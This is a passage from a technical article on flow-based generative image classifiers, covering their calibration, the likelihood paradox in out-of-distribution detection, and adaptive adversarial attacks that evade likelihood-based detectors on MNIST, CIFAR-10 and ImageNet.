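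They also measured calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. For instance, 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence should be right. The last column below gives the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, among groups of predictions with similar confidence.

| Training | CIFAR-10 error | Bits/dim | Largest calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
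| Plain maximum likelihood | 61.75% | 4.81 | 30.6 |
| Same, with centres fixed apart | 40.04% | 4.83 | 70.6 |
| Information bottleneck, β = 3,072 | 10.27% | 5.25 | 3.3 |
| Classification term only | 8.72% | 17.27 | 13.9 |
| ResNet | 6.51% | – | 29.3 |

Raising β from 1 to 3,072 cut the error rate by a factor of six and worsened the density model by less than a tenth. Calibration also improved greatly, although the largest calibration gap can depend on a few predictions in one group. An average weighted by the number of predictions shows a smaller advantage over the ResNet, 0.54 compared with 0.76 points. The plain generative classifiers were badly calibrated, so modelling the density does not by itself make confidence reliable.

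Ardizzone and colleagues also inspected what the network had learned about a class by drawing random codes from that class's Gaussian and running the network backwards. For frogs, the images contained only frog-like textures, which they took to mean that the classifier recognised frogs by texture alone. A generative classifier can therefore still be excessively invariant, even though its density depends on the whole image.

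### An ImageNet classifier

Mackowiak and colleagues applied the same loss to ImageNet, using the coupling network that came within about a percentage point of ResNet-50. Their β includes a constant scaling factor, so β = 1 here is not plain maximum likelihood. The overconfidence figure is the error rate among predictions made with at least 99.7% confidence, divided by 0.3%, the highest error rate those predictions should have.

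| β | Accuracy | Bits/dim | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (density only) | – | 2.59 | – |
| 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 71.73% | 6.14 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 73.69% | 8.72 | 4.31 |
| 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 | 4.73 |
| 16 | 75.54% | 17.43 | 4.15 |
| 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 | 4.94 |
| No density term | 76.27% | 47.01 | 5.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | – | 6.75 |

As β increases, accuracy rises steadily but the density model gets worse. A model that gave every possible 8-bit image the same probability would need 8 bits per dimension. Every version with an accuracy above 72% needs more than that, so the versions that come close to ResNet-50 in accuracy are worse models of photographs than a uniform distribution. A defender who wants to use the densities has to accept a less accurate classifier.

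The trade-off may arise partly because the two tasks use different parts of the picture. Mackowiak and colleagues measured which pixels influence the features at the centre of the network's final grid. At β of 4 or less, the main region of influence was about 64 pixels wide, no wider than the downsampling steps alone would make it. This suggests that local detail matters more for the likelihood than the long-range structure that helps identify an object.

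The generative classifiers were less overconfident than ResNet-50. At β = 1, about 1.2% of their most confident predictions were wrong, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. More than half of this improvement remained without the density term, so modelling the images can't explain all of it. Mackowiak and colleagues suspect that the arrangement of the centres is responsible. Similar classes have centres close together, which makes the classifier less certain when choosing between them. For example, the distance between the centres for "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" is enough by itself to produce an average uncertainty of 20%.

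The class centres account for part of the network's extra size. Learning 1,000 centres with 150,528 free coordinates each would require about 150 million parameters, so Mackowiak and colleagues freely learned only the coordinates for the channel averages and built the rest from 128 shared patterns. The averages contributed by far the most to the classification, but leaving out the other coordinates lowered accuracy by several percentage points.

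The generative classifiers handled degraded images worse than ResNet-50, although such classifiers also had a reputation for coping well with them. Mackowiak and colleagues tested 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each. ResNet-50 had a combined error score of 78.2, while the generative classifiers scored between 83.1 and 98.5, with the highest error at β = 1. The generative classifiers also lost more accuracy than ResNet-50 relative to their performance on clean images.

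Their predictions did become more uncertain on corrupted images than ResNet-50's. At β = 2, the likelihood test also separated most noisy images from clean ones, but did worse than chance on snow. The poor accuracy may be specific to these models, since *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers outperformed ordinary ones on five benchmarks where the test data differ systematically from the training data.

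### Flow-based classifiers since 2025

Flows have recently become much better at generating images. TARFlow, a leading design, divides an image into patches and uses a transformer to shift and scale each patch by amounts computed from earlier patches. The network can reverse these changes one patch at a time, starting with the first.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Flowing Backwards*, tested how well TARFlow classifies. This network takes the class as an additional input, so comparing all 1,000 ImageNet classes directly would take 1,000 runs per image. They instead gave the network an equal blend of all the classes and computed the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each class's weight. They then predicted the class with the largest gradient, which is the one where increasing the weight would raise the likelihood fastest. This approximation needs one forward and one backward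 pass.

TARFlow correctly classified only 39.97% of ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Chen and colleagues raised its accuracy to 57.02% by adding a training term that aligns the flow's internal features with those of a pretrained vision network. Aligning the blocks nearest the image instead raised accuracy to 61.63% but made the generated images worse.

Longer likelihood training did not reliably improve accuracy. The accuracy of the 64-pixel model rose from 37.43% to 39.97% between 400,000 and a million training steps. The accuracy of a second model, which works on compressed versions of 256-pixel images, fell from 45.97% to 40.22% over the same period, although its generated images improved. Much better flows still have the weakness Fetaya and colleagues identified, and the gains in accuracy came from a network trained for other purposes.

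In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used TARFlow to measure how close ordinary classifiers come to the best possible accuracy on generated images. They trained a separate flow for each class of animal photograph (cats, dogs and wild animals), generated the images from these flows, and combined the flows with Bayes' rule. The flows' densities are correct by definition for images they generated, so Bayes' rule gives the best possible answer. The best possible accuracy on these images was 99.77%. This figure is weak evidence of how accurately the flows would classify real photographs.

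Other recent systems place a flow after an ordinary network. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* uses a conventional encoder to compress each image, followed by a flow with one Gaussian per galaxy type, trained with an information-bottleneck loss. The system classified about 80% of galaxies correctly across ten types, but only 41% of those with disturbed shapes. The encoder had removed fine structures such as spiral arms before the flow could use them, so several types of spiral galaxy were hard to tell apart.

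*SAFe* (2026) looks for inputs that fit no known class when segmenting an image, which means labelling each of its parts. Its flows model the features that another network extracts, with the class as an additional input, and it combines the likelihoods under all known classes to look for these anomalies. Modelling features is easier than modelling images, but it removes the guarantee that no information is lost. Two images with the same features receive the same density, however different they look.

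## Does a good model of the data guarantee that attacks are detected?

A likelihood test stops an attacker only if the inputs that fool the classifier also have abnormal densities. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case in which even a nearly perfect density model fails to detect attacks. Flows trained on photographs also fail for other reasons, even when their inverses are numerically stable.

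### The likelihood test and the typicality test

The simplest likelihood test rejects an image whose density falls below a threshold. The defender chooses the threshold using real images, some of which the test will reject by mistake. Fetaya and colleagues set theirs at 1.4 bits per dimension for MNIST, which accepted every test digit, and at 4.0 for CIFAR-10, which accepted only 78.6% of the test photographs. (More bits per dimension mean a lower density.)

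A lower limit on density alone can miss abnormal images, because in a space with many dimensions the point of highest density is not a typical sample. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, the density is highest at the centre, where every coordinate is 0. But each squared coordinate averages 1, so a random sample lies at a distance of about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre. Practically no sample lands near the centre, although the log density there is 1,536 nats (natural-log units) higher than at distance 55. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set.

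Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed a test that also rejects densities that are too high. It takes a batch of one or more images and computes

| average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training images |

The test rejects the batch if this difference exceeds a limit chosen so that about 99% of batches of real images pass. For example, if the training images average 3.4 bits per dimension and the limit is 0.3, the test accepts values from 3.1 to 3.7 and rejects an image at 2.4 as too likely.

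### Why dense mistakes should be rare

An adversarial example can pass the likelihood test only if it lies where the classifier is wrong and the density is high. Probability is density times volume, so if this region were large, then under the model, much of the data would fall there. A good model cannot be confidently wrong about much of the data, so the region must be small. An ordinary classifier has no such limit, because the inputs it confidently misclassifies can fill a huge volume where real images almost never occur.

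The attacker can move an image only a short distance Δ, so the original image must lie within Δ of the region of dense mistakes. If that region is tiny, it seems few images could be that close to it.

This last step fails in high dimensions. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so a ball of radius 1 fills a fraction 1.1^(−d) of a concentric ball of radius 1.1. This fraction is 83% in two dimensions, 39% in ten, about 7 × 10⁻⁵ in 100, and about 10⁻¹²⁷ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. In high dimensions, nearly every point of the larger ball therefore lies outside the smaller one but within 0.1 of it.

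### A ball inside a shell

Fetaya and colleagues used this geometry to build a counterexample. Its parameters are adjustable, and the values below are for an example in 100 dimensions. Two equally common classes, A and B, occupy three regions around the same centre: a ball of radius 1, an inner shell between radii 1 and 1.1, and an outer shell between radii 2 and 3. Within each region, the points of a class are spread evenly.

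| Region | True share of A | True share of B | Model's share of A | Model's share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1% | 0.1% | 0.007% | 0.1% |
| Inner shell | 99% | 0 | 99.993% | 0 |
| Outer shell | 0 | 99.9% | 0 | 99.9% |

The model is perfect for class B. Its one small mistake is to spread class A evenly over the ball of radius 1.1. The unit ball holds so little of that volume that the model puts only 0.007% of class A there, instead of the correct 1%.

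The attack then works as follows:

1. Almost half of all inputs (99% of class A) lie in the inner shell. Only class A occurs there, and the model classifies these inputs correctly with complete confidence.
2. The attacker moves such an input towards the centre by at most 0.1, which takes it into the unit ball.
3. The input still belongs to class A, because A is ten times as common as B in the ball. The true probability of A there is 91%.
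4. The model underestimates A in the ball, so it gives B a probability of 93% and answers wrongly.
5. The model's density in the ball is about 15 times its density in the inner shell, so the likelihood test accepts the input.

The standard measure of a model's error is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from the true distribution p, where q is the model, and it is zero only if the two are identical. KL(q‖p) swaps their roles. In this example, KL(p‖q) is only about 0.020 nats and KL(q‖p) only about 0.005 nats, because the model is wrong only about the ball, where the data rarely fall.

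More dimensions allow an even better model and more confident mistakes. Let λ be the true share of class A in the ball, ε the largest divergence allowed, and δ the largest doubt allowed in both the true class and the model's answer. For a small δ and a large d, the construction needs

((1 − δ)/δ)² · (1 + Δ)^(−d) < λ < ε / (d · log(1 + Δ))

As d grows, the lower limit shrinks exponentially while the upper limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/d, so a suitable λ exists when d is large enough. The formal theorem guarantees that more than a third of inputs are vulnerable to attack, and the construction can bring the share close to half.

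A typicality test could catch this attack, because the density is higher in the ball than anywhere else. But that test would fail too if the data were slightly different. If the remaining 99.9% of class B were in a distant ball of radius about 1.07 instead of the outer shell, half of all normal inputs would have the same density as the attacked ones.

The counterexample shows that a small KL divergence does not, in general, guarantee that attacks are detectable. It doesn't show that photographs have this geometry, and a guarantee might still hold for data whose shape is restricted in known ways. Fetaya and colleagues point out that the construction depends on the data rather than on how the model learns, which leaves open whether real adversarial examples are caused by the model or the data.

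### Why the wrong class does not look abnormal

A defender might still hope that an image would look abnormal under the wrong class, since the classifier has learned to tell the classes apart. But telling classes apart takes only a small difference in density. With C equally common classes, the correct class gets a probability of at least 1 − δ if its log density exceeds every other by

log C + log((1 − δ)/δ)

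For ten classes and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats. (Fetaya and colleagues give "about 6", which is the same gap in base-10 logarithms.)

Log densities of CIFAR-10 images run to thousands of nats and vary so much between images that a drop of 13.8 nats is too small to detect. The rejection threshold of 4.0 bits per dimension is about 1,000 nats below the log density of the average test image, and more than a fifth of real test images still fall below it. Fetaya and colleagues compared each test image's density under its correct class with its density under the most probable wrong class, and found that the wrong label did not make the image an outlier. For the wrong label to lower the log density by 1,000 nats, the classifier would have to give the wrong class a probability of around e^(−1,000), which is far more confidence than its 84% accuracy can justify.

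### High densities for foreign images

Flows can even give images from an unrelated dataset higher densities than their own training images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured 3.464 bits per dimension on its test photographs, but only 2.389 on the house numbers of SVHN. Fewer bits mean higher density, and the average log-density of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher per image. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST, which contains grey pictures of clothing, likewise gave higher densities to MNIST digits. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

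Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and two other types of generative model had the same problem. A flow trained on house numbers did not have this problem, since it gave lower densities to photographs than to house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they sit inside the region that the photographs occupy. The same effect occurs with a Gaussian, even if the model is perfect. If the training data have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, other data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 have an average log-density 0.375 nats higher per coordinate, or 1,152 nats higher over 3,072 coordinates. As the explanation predicts, reducing the contrast of photographs raised their density under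 the model.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause inside the coupling layers. An affine layer can raise the density by multiplying pixels by a large scale, but only if the shift has first brought those pixels close to zero. Otherwise the code grows large and its Gaussian density falls. So the layer learns to predict the pixels it changes from the ones it leaves alone. In a common design, these two sets alternate like the squares of a chessboard, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so they are enough for a good prediction. This works for clothing, digits and house numbers, and best for simple images with large patches of one colour.

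Splitting the image into top and bottom halves did not remove the problem, because the first layer encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top. A flow trained only on clothing could therefore reconstruct half of a digit. Adding a narrow bottleneck to the layers' internal networks prevented much of this and gave clothing a higher density than digits. But in a flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, house numbers still had a slightly higher density than faces.

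Maximum likelihood training does not prevent a model from assigning high density to foreign images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density model and any finite set of foreign images, another model exists with the same density on every training image and an arbitrarily high density on the foreign ones. The architecture influences which of these models training produces.

Even the true density is an unreliable guide to what is abnormal, because it depends on how the data are encoded. Suppose a pixel value x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If a camera stores x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 for a dark pixel with x = 0.1 and 0.56 for a bright one with x = 0.9. The dark pixel now looks much more normal than the bright one, although only the encoding has changed. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*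 (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that a suitable invertible re-encoding can give the points almost any densities. Such a re-encoding can also swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one without changing the overall distribution, so the typicality test has the same weakness.

### Blends of two images

Images from other datasets are a crude test, since an attacker usually starts from a real image of a known class. Fetaya and colleagues therefore took pairs of correctly classified images from different classes and blended them in 100 proportions, from almost entirely one image to almost entirely the other. A good density model should reject the blends in the middle, which look like double exposures.

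On MNIST, density fell sharply between the two digits being blended, and every blend passed the likelihood test in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs. These blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real photographs, and the same test rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without crossing a region of low density. Lower contrast may explain part of the blends' high likelihood, since an equal blend of two unrelated images has about half the pixel variance of the originals.

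MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in how much of an image its class determines. Knowing that a digit is a 1 makes most of its pixels predictable, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't tell you the cat's position, pose or surroundings. Fetaya and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey CIFAR-10 photographs, blurred to different degrees. The digits remained just as easy to classify, but the images became much harder to model.

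| Images | Accuracy | Bits/dim |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on unblurred photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With unblurred backgrounds, the model again assigned blends of two images as high a likelihood as real ones, although its classification accuracy was 98%. Poor classification therefore can't explain the failure on CIFAR-10. Detection worked on MNIST largely because its images contain little besides the digit, so success there is weak evidence that detection would work on photographs.

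### Proposed corrections

The typicality test works well on several images at once. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Nalisnick and colleagues detected 42% of pairs of house numbers and all batches of ten, while rejecting about 1% of batches of CIFAR-10 images. But an attacker may submit only one image. The test also fails when the model assigns two datasets the same range of densities, as with Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10.

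Mackowiak and colleagues applied a two-sided test to single images with their ImageNet classifiers. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal image scores as more abnormal than a random normal one, so 50% is chance. Averaged over 15 types of image corruption, AUROC was 73.6% at β = 2 but fell to 55.8% at β = 32, where the classifier was nearly as accurate as ResNet-50. Their most accurate version, trained without the density term, had an AUROC of 44.2%.

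Other corrections adjust the density for how simple the image is. One uses how much a standard compression program can shrink the image, and another divides the density by that of a second, more general model. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared these methods on the same type of flow, a Residual Flow. In each column below, the flow's own dataset comes first and the foreign one second.

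| Score (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 2.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% | 97.9% |
| Corrected for compression | 79.4% | 62.5% | 57.4% | 34.1% |
| Typicality | 88.7% | 36.3% | 60.8% | 96.9% |
| Ratio to a second model | 85.1% | 70.2% | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| SPEM | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Similarity alone | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.99% | 100% |

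The three older corrections greatly improve detection of house numbers, but each does worse than chance on at least one other pair, so a defender would have to know what kind of abnormal image to expect.

SPEM, Kim and Yoon's own method, avoids this by using an ordinary ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. It compares the features of each input with those of the flow's training images and adds more noise to the input when they are less similar. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 at a similarity of 0.95, and 0.16 at a similarity of 0.6. The flow then computes the density of the noisy image, which decreases as noise is added.

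The flow contributes little to these results, since the ResNet's similarity score does at least as well without it. Detection was just as good when Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. The flow did help when they replaced the similarity scores with artificial, less informative ones. It raised AUROC from about 76% to 82% when trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

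Applying a flow to another network's features has a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features from EfficientNet, another ImageNet classifier. The flows trained on CelebA or SVHN detected images from other datasets almost perfectly, but the one trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 73% against SVHN's house numbers. Newer types of flow have not removed the problem. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still finds flows worse at this task than dedicated discriminative models, and proposes examining local parts of a continuous flow instead of relying on one density for the whole image.

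All these corrections are meant to detect images from a different source, not images that an attacker has optimised to pass the test. The most successful ones also depend on an ordinary, non-invertible network, which a white-box attacker can target along with the flow.

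## What happens when attacks are designed for these classifiers?

An attacker who knows about a likelihood test can compute an image's density as the defender does and search for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the test. Researchers have tried this on flow-based classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The outcome depends heavily on the attack. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack designed to evade the detector succeeded 6% of the time, while another succeeded 100%.

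### What a fair test requires

When a classifier has a detector, an attack succeeds if it finds an image within the bound that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The attack therefore has to target both together. Attacking the classifier alone tests the detector only against attackers who don't know about it. Evaluators must also report how many unaltered images the detector rejects, because a detector that rejected everything would stop every attack.

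Standard attacks are often easy to detect for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented thirteen published defences, point out that the Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss and produces images that the model classifies with abnormally high confidence. A detector can pick up either trait. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both by choosing a real image of another class and changing the attacked image until its logits matched those of the real one.

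One of the thirteen defences adds random noise to a CIFAR-10 image and checks how much the logits change. Its reported detection rate was 71.4% for attacks with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. The logit-matching attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector detected only 17% of the altered images when it used a single source of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector detected none of them.

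An invertible network gives each image a different code, so an attacker cannot make an image whose complete code matches another's. But the likelihood test reduces the image to a single number, and the classifier uses only the distances from the code to the class centres, so the attacker needs to match only those few quantities.

A fair test also needs attacks that work without gradients, because a defence can make gradients unreliable. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this can happen. A defence can shatter gradients through non-differentiable steps or numerical instability, randomise them by adding noise to the network or the input, or make them explode or vanish by running a network repeatedly on its own output. Affine coupling layers can become numerically unstable even close to the training images, so flow-based classifiers may be prone to shattering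 gradients unintentionally.

The results of different attacks then have to be combined image by image, because a real attacker can try them all and keep whatever works. One attack's failure on an image doesn't prove that no other attack would succeed. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on images 1 to 6 out of ten, and attack B fools it on images 5 to 10. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 40%, but together they fool the classifier on every image, so the robust accuracy is 0%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image and then averaging over the images.

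They also require the attacker to design the attack after the defender has finalised the defence, and to design a new one if the defence changes. The final attack is like unseen test data, which loses its value if the defender keeps adjusting the defence in response to the results.

### A generative classifier based on random codes

One of the thirteen defences was a generative classifier that Li and colleagues published in 2019. It is a variational autoencoder rather than an invertible network, which means it encodes each image as a short random code and decodes the code back into an image. For each class, the classifier draws ten codes and scores each with four terms. One term measures how well the code reproduces the image, and another measures how well it predicts the class. The other two measure how probable the code is. The CIFAR-10 version works on features from VGG, an ordinary image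 classifier, instead of on pixels. A detector rejects an image if its class probabilities are too far from the average for training images of that class.

In the original evaluation on MNIST, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack failed to reduce accuracy to zero even with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5. This was a warning sign, because that bound lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square, which no classifier can label correctly more than about a tenth of the time.

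Tramèr and colleagues first tried random changes to the image within an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3. After a few thousand tries, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. The classifier's own randomness caused the drop. It misclassified the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit it until the answer was wrong.

They then looked for more reliable attacks. Of the four terms in the score, only the one for predicting the class differed much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone, averaged over 100 codes, cut accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack was not designed to evade the detector, but the detector caught only 20% of the attacked MNIST images and 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

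Attacking the detector's score directly was slow and did not work. On CIFAR-10, altering an image to match the VGG features of a real image from another class worked every time against the classifier and detector together. On MNIST, each altered image had a 90% chance of succeeding, or 100% when the classifier used the same random numbers on every run.

A flow-based classifier avoids some of these weaknesses. It always gives the same answer for the same image, and if it works directly on pixels, there is no lossy feature extractor to exploit. But it shares the weakness that made the simplest attack possible, because the terms that model the image hardly distinguish one class from another.

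### Flow-based classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Fetaya and colleagues attacked the two more accurate versions of their Glow classifier, the reweighted one and the split one. They allowed an ℓ2 change of up to 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255, or about 0.13, on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is about a quarter of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses. A change at the CIFAR-10 limit, spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, shifts each by about 0.6 of a brightness step.

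The classifiers were tested against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients, and the boundary attack, which doesn't. Each attack was first run in its standard form, which ignores the detector, and then modified to evade it.

For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they added a detection loss:

max(0, −log p(x*) − T)

Here x* is the altered image and T is the detection threshold. In bits per dimension, with T = 4.0, an image at 4.3 has a loss of 0.3, and one at 3.9 has a loss of zero. The attack therefore works to increase an image's likelihood only while the detector rejects it.

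For the boundary attack, Fetaya and colleagues treated everything the detector rejects as an eleventh class, "non-image", and required the attack to reach one of the ten original classes. The boundary attack normally starts from random noise, but the detector rejects all random noise. They instead started with a real image of the target class that the detector accepted, and moved it towards the image under attack.

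The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The figures in brackets include the attacks that the detector caught.

| Dataset | Attack | Aimed at detector | Reweighted | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | no | 0% (100%) | 1% (100%) |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | yes | 17% (100%) | 14% (100%) |
| MNIST | Boundary | no | 43% (82%) | 36% (80%) |
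| MNIST | Boundary | yes | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | no | 0% (97%) | 0% (0%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | yes | 6% (99%) | 3% (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | no | 67% (100%) | 72% (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | yes | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

On CIFAR-10, the modified boundary attack defeated both versions completely. The detector missed every attack, even though it was strict enough to reject more than a fifth of ordinary test photographs. Even the standard boundary attack, which was not designed to avoid detection, escaped it about 70% of the time.

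The modified Carlini-Wagner attack escaped detection in only 6% and 3% of cases, so a researcher who used no other attack could have reached the opposite conclusion, that the detector stops at least 94% of adaptive attacks. A gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one is a warning sign of gradient masking, although Fetaya and colleagues do not identify the cause. The Carlini-Wagner attack's combined loss may also be hard to minimise, because it has to shrink the change to the input, alter the classifier's answer and raise the input's density at the same time.

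One entry in the table looks wrong. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack never fooled the split classifier on CIFAR-10, but the modified one fooled it every time. Adding a second goal can't make the first one easier to achieve, so either the standard attack failed to run properly or the entry is a misprint.

On MNIST, the modified boundary attack never succeeded, although the standard one escaped detection in 43% and 36% of cases. Fetaya and colleagues attribute this to the modified attack's path, which may pass only through images that the detector accepts. The detector rejects nearly all blends of two different digits, so the attack gets stuck near its starting image. The standard attack can pass through rejected images and sometimes ends up at an accepted one.

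The attack that succeeded 0% of the time thus got stuck in its search, while the one that succeeded 43% of the time found adversarial examples that went undetected. If an image counts as beaten when any of the four attacks succeeds, the reweighted classifier fails on at least 43% of MNIST images, and on 60% if no two attacks succeeded on the same image. For the split classifier, these figures are 36% and 51%. By this standard, Fetaya and colleagues are too generous in describing their MNIST models as robust.

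Fetaya and colleagues also saw similar behaviour in PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, so the weakness is not specific to flows. They report that Li and colleagues had earlier found similar resistance to the Carlini-Wagner attack in their own classifier, but had not tried the boundary attack. This explains why the earlier study could reach a more favourable result.

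### A flow-based classifier on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues did not propose their ImageNet classifier as a defence. They wanted to know whether the natural resistance that others had reported for generative classifiers on MNIST would carry over to large photographs. They used a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, and minimised

size of the change + c × classification loss + d × detection loss

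The attack gives a weight d to evading the two-sided likelihood test, and d was set to 0, 66 or 1,000. A second setting, κ, determines how far the target's logit must exceed the next highest. At 0.01 a narrow lead is enough, at 1 the classifier has to be confident in the wrong answer, and at infinity the attack makes it as confident as possible. Combining the three values of d with the three of κ gave nine attacks on each version of the classifier.

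With d = 0, attacks had to change inputs about twice as much to fool the generative classifiers as to fool ResNet-50. The changes had to be larger still when attacks also tried to evade the detector or aimed for higher confidence. Even at d = 1,000, the detector still worked reasonably well in some cases against attacks aimed directly at it.

A change twice as large can still be very small. In tests by Brendel and colleagues, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a median change of about an eighth of a brightness step per pixel to fool ResNet-50. That attack differed from this one, but doubling its figure gives about a quarter of a step, which nobody could see. Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that their classifier does not fully prevent adversarial attacks.

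The detector's partial success is weaker evidence than it seems, because all nine attacks use gradients. On CIFAR-10, attacks using the same combination of attack and detection loss succeeded 3% to 6% of the time, while the modified boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded every time against the same classifiers. Mackowiak and colleagues report no gradient-free attack in their main paper.

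They also measure detection by AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, whereas a defender has to choose one. If the scores of real and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 80%, a threshold that rejects 1% of real images catches only about 13% of the attacks. The main paper also doesn't give a robust accuracy at a fixed bound, so readers can't compare the classifier directly with defences that do.

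### Attacks on the likelihood itself

An attacker can manipulate the density that the likelihood test depends on, even without a classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) ran PGD on a flow's log-likelihood instead of a classification loss. Their attack can lower the likelihood of a normal image so that a detector would reject it, or raise the likelihood of an abnormal image so that it would be accepted.

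A single Gaussian shows why small changes can have such large effects. Suppose the training data have a standard deviation of 1 along one coordinate and 0.01 along another. Moving a point 0.05 from the centre lowers its log density by about 0.001 nats along the first coordinate and by 12.5 nats along the second. Pope and colleagues prove that at the centre of a Gaussian, the most damaging direction is the one in which the data vary least. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a pattern that makes them differ moves the image in a direction in which the data vary little.

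They attacked Glow models with ℓ∞ bounds from 1 to 8 brightness steps. The table gives the average bits per dimension for a model trained on CIFAR-10. A higher number means a lower likelihood. The table also shows two models they trained to resist the attack.

| Training | No attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Attacked images only | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
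| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Changing each pixel value by one brightness step was enough to raise the ordinary model's figure from 3.4 to 6.3. Random noise had a much smaller effect than the attack on RealNVP, an older flow with affine coupling layers. For celebrity portraits, noise of up to 8 brightness steps raised the average from 2.9 to 5.8, while 50 iterations of the attack raised it to 24.9. A flow trained on pictures of bedrooms was less sensitive than the CIFAR-10 one, but its average still rose from 2.4 to 27.0.

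The reverse attack also worked. Pope and colleagues changed an image of pure noise by at most 8 steps per value, which brought it down to 4.2 bits per dimension. It still looked like noise, but they describe the likelihoods at this bound as on a par with those of normal images. A detector that relied on the ordinary model could therefore reject a normal-looking photograph and accept noise.

This sensitivity may explain why Fetaya and colleagues could detect the standard Carlini-Wagner attack so easily. An attack designed without regard to the density can easily move the image in a direction where the density collapses. The detector catches such an attack only because the attacker has not tried to avoid that direction.

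Adversarial training, the usual remedy for classifiers, trains a network on the images it currently handles worst. Pope and colleagues applied it to flows. They show that, for a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, each round of this training leaves the centre in place and multiplies the variance by the same factor, so the model becomes less sensitive by becoming more spread out.

This can make the model fit unaltered data much worse. Suppose the data have 3,072 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move a point by 0.5. A typical point lies about 55 from the centre, and moving it outward lowers its log density by about 28 nats. If training has quadrupled the model's variance, the same move lowers it by only 7 nats. But the average log density of unaltered points falls by 977 nats, because the model spreads its probability over a much larger volume.

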